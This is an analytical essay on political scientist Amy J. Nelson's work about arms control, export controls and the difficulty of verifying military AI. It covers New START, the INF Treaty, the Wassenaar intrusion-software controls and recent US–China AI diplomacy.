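# Amy J. Nelson on verifying and governing military AI

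## What arms control was built to count and inspect

Arms control is the set of agreements, organisations and processes that states use to regulate certain weapons and related technology. The best-known examples are the nuclear treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, which covered large physical objects such as missiles, silos, submarines and bombers. Amy J. Nelson, an American political scientist, argues that this history left arms control badly suited to digital technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), which spread as files and code and leave inspectors little to look at.

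Nelson interned with the US arms control delegation in Vienna in 2011. From December 2013 to August 2015, she was a contractor at the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses American arms exports. She later held research posts at the National Defense University (2018–21) and, from 2021, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She now directs the Future Security Scenarios Lab at New America, another think tank. Her book, *The Arms Control Paradox*, is listed for publication by Stanford University Press on 15 September 2026.

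### Limits and transfers

In her doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) uses the term "arms control" broadly. It includes freezing, limiting or eliminating a category of weapons, banning tests, prohibiting dangerous military activities, regulating transfers of arms or dual-use materials (those with both civilian and military uses), and making forces more transparent. These measures do two quite different jobs, which Nelson often discusses together.

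Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It depends on a promise by the state being examined, and much of the evidence comes from that state's own territory, with its consent. Under export control, a government sets rules for its own companies and citizens about which goods, software and technical data they may send abroad, and to whom. The buyer's government need not have promised anything. Supplier governments often coordinate these rules through a regime, a set of agreements, rules and bodies that together manage one kind of weapon or technology. The members agree on a control list of the items and technologies they will all regulate, and a licensing officer compares each application with the list.

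Two measures from 1987, discussed together in *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson 2019), show the difference between inspecting weapons and restricting their supply. In April the United States and its closest industrial allies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members agreed not to transfer missiles able to carry a 500 kg warhead 300 km, or their key components. In December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which each gave up all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty also let American inspectors into Soviet bases. The regime gave nobody access to Argentina's or Iraq's missile programmes, but it made parts and know-how harder to buy, and Anderson and Nelson judge that it probably delayed several programmes.

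In a 2023 commentary for Brookings, *Arms control needs a shot in the arm*, Nelson called export controls the "sibling mechanism" of arms control treaties. Both depend on somebody being able to say exactly what the regulated item is. A party that breaks a treaty limit can in principle come back into compliance, but when an export control fails, the item has left and the supplier may have no way of getting it back.

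Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and data exchanges, lower the risk of misjudgement without necessarily limiting any weapon. They are less demanding for governments than weapons limits. They are important in Nelson's theory, and New START helps to explain why.

### How the counting worked

New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not. By convention, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, because neither side keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers in peacetime and inspectors would have found none to count.

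To check the numbers, each government twice a year gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Between exchanges, each side notified the other when an item moved, entered service or was sent to be destroyed. Inspectors could visit up to 18 times a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads sat on each missile. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the objects on top, which were under covers that hid their design. Both sides also used satellites to watch the silos, submarine ports and airfields throughout.

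Eighteen visits were too few to cover two arsenals, so they served as a sample. Because the inspectors chose which missile to examine, a government that falsified its database could not know which false entry they would pick. The method requires objects that are few, large, slow to build and hard to move unseen, and a host government that lets inspectors in.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 with the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023 the United States declared that refusal a violation. The next month Russia suspended the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. For the treaty's last three years, there was almost no way to check those numbers. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, calls what remained a "hollow shell". The treaty expired in February 2026.

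### Verification as a supply of information

How much that loss matters depends on what one thinks verification is for. Nelson's answer comes from decision theory. She encountered the field in the 2000s, when she worked in a neuroeconomics laboratory and co-wrote a paper on how the brain values choices under risk and ambiguity.

Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, uses the same distinction for states. Under risk, a decision-maker does not know which state of the world will come about but does know how probable each one is. The expected value of an action *A* is then a sum over the possible states *s*, each outcome's worth *u* weighted by its probability *p*:

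EU(*A*) = *p*₁*u*(*A*, *s*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*A*, *s*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*A*, *sₙ*)

The rational choice is the action with the highest total. Under uncertainty the probabilities are missing, so nobody can calculate that total. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on an urn with a known half-and-half mix, although they have no reason to think the unknown urn is less favourable. Nelson writes that people who must choose among options with unknown odds tend to stall, and that they fall back on mental shortcuts if they cannot stall.

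Nelson argues that arms control negotiators are nearly always in this position. They do not know what the other side has or intends. They cannot foresee the next change in weapons technology or outside shocks such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which ended any chance that the United States would ratify the 1979 SALT II treaty. Intelligence agencies supply estimates, but Nelson thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to have much confidence in them.

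The shortcuts Nelson identifies lead negotiators to count weapons. Negotiators plan for the worst case, or for a war fought with only one kind of weapon. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev bargained over missiles but set aside the British and French ones. Negotiators also simplify. Nelson cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that what would happen in a war is very hard to estimate, whereas the weapons each side owns are fairly easy to measure, so talks settle on the weapons even though the link between the two is weak. This leads to ceilings and bans on whole categories of weapons, and to narrow, short-term agreements that limit what a state can lose if its partner cheats. Nelson calls all this "risk reduction".

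Nelson's alternative, "uncertainty management", treats ignorance as permanent. Under this approach, agreements should cover more kinds of weapon, include a standing body to settle disputes, let the parties revise their obligations by consent, and keep information flowing through inspections, notifications and data exchanges. In her dissertation, Nelson notes that verification serves both approaches. It reduces risk by deterring cheating, and it helps each side adapt by giving it a continuing view of the other. This second function can justify inspections even where there is no ceiling to check.

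Albertson, writing about what should replace New START, reaches a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. He wants a new US–Russian treaty built on data exchanges, notifications and inspections. He thinks its numerical limits could be looser than before or absent, partly so that Washington can respond to China's build-up.

Nelson's evidence that such agreements last longer is weaker than the theory. Her dissertation examined 42 negotiations from 1945 to 2010, all involving the United States, and found that the likelihood of withdrawal fell to zero as agreements became broader and included more confidence-building measures. Students coded the negotiations, with no second round to test whether different coders would agree. She also concedes that the data do not support her claim that aiming for weapons limits makes agreement easier to reach.

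Later events count against the main finding. Nelson (2019), in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control*, still held that states are less likely to leave a treaty that gives them more access and information, and named the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as having the most intrusive monitoring of any agreement. The United States had left that deal the year before. In 2020 it also left the Open Skies Treaty, whose purpose was mutual observation flights. Information may well be what makes an agreement valuable, but it does not always keep governments from leaving.

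Scholars also disagree about whether uncertainty helps or hinders arms control. The paradox in the title of Nelson's book is that growing uncertainty makes broad agreements both urgent and nearly impossible to reach. According to CSIS's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, uncertainty can create the conditions for arms control, particularly when it comes from domestic instability in a rival state. Governments may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, or guard against deception by insisting on a heavily monitored one. The two views do not directly contradict each other, since Nelson means agreements that cover many states and many weapons. But if Vaynman is right, an uncertain period is a better time to negotiate than Nelson's title suggests.

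### A treaty with fixed definitions

The INF Treaty is Nelson's main example of an agreement that could not adapt. It banned ground-launched missiles of certain ranges, nuclear or conventional, worldwide and indefinitely, but only for the United States and the Soviet Union. That suited the 1980s, when unclassified analyses found only eight states able to produce missiles with ranges above 300 km on their own or with limited help. In the following decades, other countries built up arsenals of the kinds of missiles the two had given up. In 2007 Russia, with American approval, tried to persuade those countries to join the treaty or scrap their missiles. When that failed, Anderson and Nelson write, Russia secretly developed a banned cruise missile, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The United States publicly accused Russia of this in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

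The treaty's categories also reflected the inspection technology of its time. Nelson cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, who points out that inspectors in the 1980s could tell an intermediate-range missile from a long-range one but had no technology to establish whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead. Inspectors now have that technology, so a new treaty could ban only nuclear-armed missiles.

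Russia's counter-accusations show more clearly how a new weapon can make a treaty's definitions ambiguous. The treaty defined a cruise missile, roughly, as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Armed drones fit that description, though the drafters had not needed to decide in 1987 whether to count them as missiles. Moscow said that American drones broke the treaty, and Washington replied that an aircraft that returns from its mission is not a missile.

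The SSC-8, by contrast, was a ground-launched cruise missile of exactly the prohibited kind. The old definition covered it, but Russia was unwilling to comply. The collapse is therefore better evidence of changing interests than of changing technology. Anderson and Nelson are fairly careful about this, saying that Russia's violation set off the crisis and that the treaty's relative rigidity "may play a key role" in its undoing.

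Nelson's point about information also applies to the INF Treaty. On-site inspections ended in May 2001, although the treaty stayed in force (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020), and Nelson argues that it lost value from then on. Her argument seems right up to a point, but the United States detected Russia's SSC-8 missile without INF inspectors, and visits to declared sites might have missed a covert programme anyway.

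Nelson recommends that future agreements include standing bodies to handle disputes, responses that begin almost automatically after a violation, and "freedom to mix", the New START practice of fixing a total and letting each side choose its own combination of forces within it. Inspectors can still count forces against that total. Her dissertation also lists deliberately vague agreements, open to later reinterpretation, among the tools of uncertainty management, but inspectors cannot check compliance with a term whose meaning the parties have left open. The more a treaty relies on vagueness to remain workable as new weapons appear, the less its inspections can establish, and this trade-off gets worse as the weapons become harder to define.

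By early 2023 Nelson saw arms control facing four challenges, most of which had little to do with technology. She wrote in the Brookings commentary that arms control looks broken after years of violations and withdrawals, and that it remains controversial because many Americans think it wrong to bargain away a strategic advantage. She also described the negotiating environment as exceptionally hard, because China has shown little interest in verification and Washington and Moscow disagree about which systems a treaty should include. Better inspection methods would do little to solve these problems.

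The remaining challenge is that arms control now has to do things it was not designed for. Nelson's examples of new weapons are precise conventional arms and possible missile defences in space, not AI. But she adds that dual-use technologies increasingly come from private companies and spread to many more capable actors, and she concludes that arms control will have to rely on export controls more than their designers intended.

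## Why software and AI are hard to count, inspect and verify

Relying more on export controls helps only if they work, and Nelson had argued for years that they were becoming less effective. In *Innovation Acceleration, Digitization, and the Arms Control Imperative* (2019), she blamed three developments: new technologies are appearing faster, weapons technology is becoming digital, and these two trends together produce what she calls diffusion and latency. She returned to the argument in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 2022, and that April she wrote a short version for general readers, *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*. Her examples include AI, malware, 3D printing and gene editing.

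### Faster innovation and digital files

Working groups of technologists and diplomats update a regime's control list, and member governments write the changes into their own law. Nelson argues that new technologies now arrive too quickly for these groups to keep up. The regime does not restrict an item's export until the item is listed, and she gives certain 3D printers as an example of this gap. In a 2018 lecture, *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Arms Control Regimes*, she attributed the faster pace partly to military demand and partly to private firms whose commercial products turn out to have military uses.

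Control lists were slow to change long before this, though. The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, but they did not modernise its list until the early 1990s. Nelson links that update to Iran's purchases of unregulated technology in her 2022 article, and to Iraq's weapons programme in her lecture. Even in a field of heavy physical equipment, more than fifteen years passed, and governments acted only after a scare. Inattention seems to explain that delay at least as well as the speed of innovation does.

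Digitization makes weapons technology harder to control at borders. Firms and armed forces now keep the designs and operating software of existing weapons as files, and many newer technologies are digital from the start. A government can put such a file on a control list and require a licence to export it, but customs officers cannot stop it at a port. Nelson writes that even under effective controls, someone can send sensitive technology out of a country "just by sending an email". She mentions design files that a recipient could use to 3D-print handguns, grenades or even parts of nuclear centrifuges.

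Nelson defines diffusion as the spread of weapons and related technology despite the regimes meant to prevent it, and uses "digital diffusion" for the spread of files, code and data. Latency is a state's potential to develop a military capability later from technology it already holds. For example, a government with no missiles might have the design files for a missile part and printers that can make it. It would not have broken any limit on missiles, but it could build a missile sooner than a count of its weapons would suggest.

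Her lecture applies this to AI, which she says diffuses rapidly because it is digital, dual-use and often open-source. She says it also adds to latency. Later events support her point about speed. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that open-source equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, two early OpenAI models, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan.

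### The attempt to control intrusion software

Nelson's main example of the difficulty of controlling software through a list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In response, Britain and France negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar list in 2013, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. One covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, and the other, which caused nearly all the trouble, concerned "intrusion software".

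To count as intrusion software, a program had to be written or altered specifically to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to get past a system's defences. It also had to either extract data from a device or change a program's normal path of execution so that it would run instructions from outside. Members controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the platforms used to command and deliver it, but not the intrusion software itself. The controlled platforms included the spyware kits that the firm Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies.

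Defensive tools do many of the same things. Security products hook into a computer's system and modify its code. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher writes a short program that exploits it. A commentary in Just Security warned that governments would find it hard to write rules that covered spyware but not vulnerability reports and automatic updaters.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, proposed a rule to put the controls into American law. The proposal received almost 300 comments. According to the official history in the Federal Register (2022), critics said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on development technology could cripple research. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned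 Over Wassenaar Arrangement* gives practical examples. Reporting a flaw could count as an export if a foreign national reads the message, and researchers often send these reports to anonymous email addresses without knowing who will read them. A company might also be unable to send threat data to its own overseas offices in time.

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to get the Wassenaar text narrowed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. Members narrowed a broad phrase, which covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and products that only deliver basic software updates. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

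Nelson considers the episode emblematic of the problems that privately developed dual-use technology causes for arms control. It does support her claim that software is hard to regulate by list. In the same 2017 revision, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement updated the entry for powerful computers by raising a processing-speed threshold from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops (*Summary of Changes*, 2017). Intrusion software has no equivalent threshold, so the drafters had to describe what the code does, and attackers and defenders write code that does the same things.

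The case is weaker evidence that innovation outruns the lists. Governments listed commercial spyware within about three years of the Arab Spring, and most of the delay came afterwards, in fixing the wording. Much of that delay was in the United States. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised at the talks, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every other member had already adopted the 2013 text. Hinck adds that the Commerce Department had made the controls broader than Wassenaar required, removed existing exemptions for commercial software and offered none for research. In her short account, Nelson does not separate the Wassenaar controls from the American rule. She attributes the trouble to overly broad language about "cybersecurity items", a term from the American rule.

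Washington's eventual solution depends less on the code than on the customer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), firms may send the listed tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. They lose that permission for many government customers in listed countries, and whenever they have reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's consent. This is workable for export control because a licensing officer can question an exporter about a buyer, but a treaty inspector would have to establish the intentions of the inspected state, which is much harder.

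### Whether diffusion leads to weapons

Nelson's third driver matters most if states can turn the files they acquire into military capability. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College who has written with Nelson, doubts that they usually can. In *Double or Nothing* (2020), he warned that dual-use technologies in "easily-diffused digital formats" might threaten strategic stability. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), he still accepts Nelson's point that digitization makes diffusion much harder to control but expects the net effect on nuclear proliferation to be small.

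Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they put it into production or wide use, and in integration, they rebuild their existing systems around it. In stabilization, other states try to contain the result. A programme can stall at any stage, often because it lacks tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and cannot write down.

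Montgomery's test case is the network run by A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. If diffusion ever speeds up proliferation, it should have done so here. But the plans were incomplete and described a difficult design that Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies could track those parts, and in 2003 they intercepted a shipment to Libya. North Korea did better with a later design, although its first nuclear test used plutonium and did not depend on the centrifuges.

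This is a good argument against assuming that every leaked file becomes a weapon, but it is less certain to apply to AI. Montgomery is writing about nuclear proliferation, where AI is a tool that might help either side, for example by speeding up the design of centrifuge parts or helping analysts find the buildings that house centrifuges. Someone who obtains centrifuge plans also doesn't gain the designers' skill, whereas a trained AI model already contains much of what its developers paid for. Lamberth and Scharre point out that running a trained model takes far less data, computing power and expertise than training one. Armed forces would still have to fit the model into weapons and command routines, and Montgomery's barriers probably apply more to that step.

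His objection is also more about consequences than verification. A government that has accepted limits on its own forces wants to know whether its rival has done the same, even if the rival would make poor use of whatever it is hiding.

### Counting, inspecting and updating

Nelson says little about verification itself. In her lecture, she wrote that confidence-building measures "rely on what can be seen and counted", that verifying limits on cyber weapons is impossible, and that "Transparency in digital realm impossible". Her 2022 article describes arms control as designed for threats "that could be seen and counted". She does not explain how an inspection of an AI system would fail. The counting problem follows fairly directly from her premises, but other writers give the fullest accounts of the other two difficulties, inspection and updating.

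Counting fails because copies are cheap. A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. If a model has one trillion of them, and each takes up one byte, the size of the file is

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ≈ 1 terabyte

A one-terabyte model fits on one ordinary drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in a little over 13 minutes. If a treaty allowed each side five such models, a sixth copy would cost about as much as a drive and look like any other drive. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a separate model, since a developer can retrain an existing one for a new purpose at a fraction of the original cost.

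The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap" verification to AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. In its view, states are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Some of those inputs are physical, and chips can be counted.

Inspection fails because identical hardware can run different software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. An inspector may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors, but not the algorithm behind them. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), data centre inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads without learning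 their design because the treaty limited only the number, whereas inspectors of AI would need to examine the software itself.

Handing over the software would not fully solve this problem. Inspectors could run tests, but a system may behave differently in situations they did not try. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a neural network by examining its internal parts. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. Earlier treaties, by contrast, relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards. The host government also has good reason to refuse access, since it might show a rival how to defeat the weapon.

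This creates a difficulty for Nelson's more recent work. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke* (2025), on cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons, she favours arms control that "focuses on qualities rather than quantities of weapons". This avoids the counting problem, but many of an autonomous weapon's important qualities are in its software, so inspectors would have to judge what they find hardest to see.

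Even a successful inspection may not stay valid for long. Lamberth and Scharre note that if a system's software determines whether it is legal, a state can update the software after the inspectors leave. This undermines the sampling method that made New START's few visits worthwhile. A host could not easily rebuild a missile between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival, but it could replace a software file in that time. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compare it later, but this would reveal a change only on the machines they checked and only at the time of the check.

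### What inspectors could still check

Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless argue that AI arms control is possible. They think states could prohibit particular uses of military AI, although a ban on all of it would be unworkable because the technology is too widespread and too hard to define. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), they argue from historical cases that success depends on whether states want restraint and whether they can achieve it. States are reluctant to give up weapons of high military value. Agreements are more likely to succeed when the rule is simple, the parties can follow it and check each other's compliance, and few countries need to join.

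One of Lamberth and Scharre's proposals is intrusive inspection with added safeguards. Devices on military systems could alert inspectors to any change in the software, or manufacturers could build the approved code into a chip that nobody can rewrite. They acknowledge that under continuous monitoring, a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and look like a violation. They call inspections "a weak option" until states can deal with rapid updates.

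Limits on visible physical traits seem more promising. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones use AI. Inspectors could then check size and payload and ignore the software. The INF Treaty similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones. But states would also have to give up remotely piloted drones that nobody considered especially dangerous, and armies that find those useful will probably refuse.

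States could also regulate behaviour, such as how close an autonomous warship may come to other vessels. Other navies could see whether the ship complied, although an update might change its behaviour overnight. Such rules would not help with AI in nuclear command and control, which an adversary cannot observe. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest restricting computing hardware.

These proposals show that Nelson's "impossible" is too strong. But all of them except intrusive inspection would regulate something visible or countable in place of the AI, which suggests that she is largely right about what arms control needs.

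### What open sources revealed about Chinese military AI

Without a treaty, outsiders have to rely on what a government publishes or fails to hide. Nelson and Gerald Epstein of the National Defense University tried this in a 2022 Brookings paper, *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*. China created the force in its 2015 military reforms to bring together space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, all fields with a lot of data for AI to process. Epstein and Nelson used public documents, scholarship and discussions with experts to examine how much the force would contribute to AI in the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

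Epstein and Nelson found that the force had signed more contracts for AI-related equipment than any other PLA service. Its missions matched at least five of the 12 major military uses of AI that China was developing, including intelligent satellites and automated cyberattack software. They concluded that the force would adopt AI for its own work without becoming the centre of the PLA's AI development, but they could not say which applications it would pursue first or whether it could make them work. They warned that China's published plans did not necessarily match its progress, and agreed with analysts who thought earlier estimates of China's AI capabilities were probably inflated.

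The study shows how little can be learned about a working system from contracts and organisation charts. Not all of that difficulty is due to AI, since China is secretive about its other weapons too, and intelligence agencies presumably knew more than two researchers using public sources. Some of the findings also support Montgomery, because the obstacles Epstein and Nelson identified included a shortage of skilled staff, little combat data and an inability to make the most advanced chips at home, all of which are problems of adoption.

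China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in 2024, less than two years after the study appeared.

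## Repairing regimes, setting norms and building confidence

Nelson mostly proposes to address these difficulties by repairing existing regimes. In her 2022 essay, she asks governments to maintain those regimes, update control lists faster, start from threats instead of technologies, share warnings between regimes and involve companies continuously. Her advice is about emerging technology in general, with AI as one example.

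The old regimes are worth keeping because new technologies do not remove old dangers. Exporters of centrifuge parts still need licences, no matter how many design files circulate. In 2019 Nelson added that preserving the regimes would help governments avoid "proliferation rollback", which means pushing a threat back to a latent state after it has emerged.

In her 2018 lecture, Nelson called faster updating a partial, near-term solution and noted that updates often succeed only in response to a crisis. She suggested more open working groups and closer coordination with industry. The dispute over intrusion software supports her point about industry, since most of the engineers who spotted the faulty wording commented two years after the diplomats had agreed on it.

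Starting from threats is a bigger change. Planners ask who might do what harm and what they would need to do it, rather than whether an item is on a list. In her lecture, Nelson recommends mapping current innovation, its military applications, when they might be ready and who would want them. This approach suits AI because a bank and a weapons laboratory may use the same model.

But the planners then have to rank the threats. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings exchange between American and Chinese scholars, considers three ways. Planners could multiply the probability of each kind of AI-related military crisis by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or they could begin with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao, one of the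 Chinese participants, finds the last method the most practical but warns that an immature technology may suddenly come into use. So planners who start from threats still don't know the odds, which is the same problem Nelson attributes to arms control negotiators.

Drones show what she means by sharing warnings, or "cross-regime harmonization". They appear on the lists of the Missile Technology Control Regime and on both of the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, and diplomats have discussed them under the UN convention on inhumane weapons, so officials in one body may learn something that officials in another need. Sharing warnings is sensible and fairly easy, but it only helps governments that belong to the regimes, and China, one of the two leading AI powers, belongs to neither the missile regime nor the Wassenaar Arrangement.

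### The nuclear precedent and Jervis's objection

Nelson's model for repairing regimes is the way governments built up nuclear export controls, filling gaps in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without reopening it. Members promised to export nuclear material, and equipment for producing it, only under international safeguards, but the treaty did not list the equipment. A group of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, therefore drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export would trigger oversight by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later extended the controls to dual-use goods.

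The nuclear suppliers' precedent transfers poorly to military AI. They were adding to a treaty under which most states would renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and no such treaty exists for AI. The suppliers were also few, and much of what they sold was heavy equipment. Nelson herself writes that recent attempts to repair regimes this way have had little success.

Nelson also raises an objection from Robert Jervis, who wrote that "the very banning of an activity may make it more attractive". She does not spell out the mechanism, but one is easy to see. When two rivals both have autonomous weapons, much of the advantage cancels out, so if both promise to give them up and only one does, the cheat gains more than it would have in an open race. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then expanded its secret biological weapons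 programme.

Bans do not always have this effect. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success so far, but attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities as failures. Armies expect much more from AI than from blinding lasers, so Jervis's objection is probably stronger for AI.

In her 2023 Brookings commentary, Nelson also doubted that the United States could lead the creation of an entirely new global regime, calling this "not particularly feasible" while the war in Ukraine was absorbing resources. Yet she ended by asking the Biden administration for "new concepts, technologies, and fora". The two positions are compatible if the new forums are smaller or less formal than a global regime, but she did not describe any new forums.

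### Norms, notifications and voluntary reports

Governments have four main ways to cooperate without a treaty. They can promote norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. They can adopt confidence-building measures such as hotlines and notifications. They can set up transparency arrangements, in which they publish or exchange information about their forces and exports. Or they can form informal groupings, whose members follow common guidelines that are not legally binding. Nelson has cited one or two examples of each, all from drones and cyber operations.

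When a norm requires governments to refrain from something, their conduct is the evidence of compliance. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by cyber means to help its own companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious activity. There were no inspections, but hacking victims and the security firms they hired could see some of the activity. Those firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions after the agreement, although the decline had begun the year before. Their count did not include thefts that the victims never noticed or ordinary spying, which the agreement did not prohibit. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

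Russia, China and two Central Asian states tried to set a broader norm in 2011, when they proposed an international code of conduct for information security at the United Nations. A revised version followed in 2015, but the United Nations never adopted the code. According to Nelson, the obstacles were that governments disagreed about what a cyberweapon is, how international law applies and how much privacy to protect, and often could not establish who was behind an attack. A norm against commercial theft was easier to state because it specified a purpose and a victim rather than a type of software.

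A hotline requires much less. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to warn each other of serious cyber incidents over the link they already used for nuclear notifications, and added a direct telephone line between senior officials. Such a system can guarantee only that a message arrives. Each side can tell whether the other answers, but not whether the answer is true. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, and the message was delivered.

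In October 2016, an informal group of more than 40 governments, including the United States, endorsed a declaration of principles for exporting and using armed drones, including respect for international law and voluntary openness about exports. Outsiders can compare export reports with photographs and trade records, but a government that leaves out a sale breaks no binding rule. China and Israel, both leading exporters, did not originally sign. According to Army Times' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration*, countries kept their own standards for using the drones.

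The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* describes the declaration as a basis for talks on more detailed standards, due to begin in early 2017. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, supported the aim but thought the text too weak to be meaningful. She had earlier written that "sometimes doing nothing is better than doing something". She worried that a low common standard might legitimise sales that governments would otherwise have to defend.

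Nelson reviews these arrangements more than she endorses them. In her lecture, she presents the drone declaration as an attempt to supplement the missile regime and asks whether the 2015 understanding might be a model for the United States and Russia. Her own suggested alternatives to arms control are destroying surplus older weapons, working with industry on detection and countermeasures, and cooperating more closely with allies.

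### What governments have promised about military AI

Since 2023 governments have used the same informal methods for military AI.

| Measure | Participants | Main promise | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Nearly 60 governments by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, trained staff, senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off | None |
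| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), 2023, 2024 and 2026 | About 60 governments in The Hague, including the United States and China; about 60 in Seoul, without China; 35 of 85 attending in A Coruña, without either | General principles for responsible use | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
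| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Exchange views and report incidents | Each side can see whether the other attends and replies |

The United States launched its Political Declaration at the end of the first REAIM summit. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said it could be a "focal point for international cooperation", according to MarketBeat's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023). Most of the declaration's measures concern how armed forces run their own programmes. A government could publish its testing policy, and allies could exchange information, but an outsider could not tell whether a particular weapon had passed its tests.

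The first version also included human control over nuclear use, but American officials dropped this when they revised the text later in 2023. Biden and Xi issued a statement on the subject a year later. It is important because the two governments agree on little else about military AI, but it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. AI might also sort the warning data or draft the options that a president sees. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar argument. Governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, although they have made no formal commitment. The military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on any one model.

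Even the narrow promise of human control is hard to check. In the Brookings exchange, Sun writes that this control must be "demonstrable", because the person supposedly in charge often does little more than formally approve. An observer would need to know how long that person had to decide, what information they saw and whether they ever refused.

The latest measures came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reported that American officials had proposed a dialogue that would include notification of AI-related national security incidents. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents.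 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council announced the same two steps but called the subject "AI". The wording differs because Donald Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".

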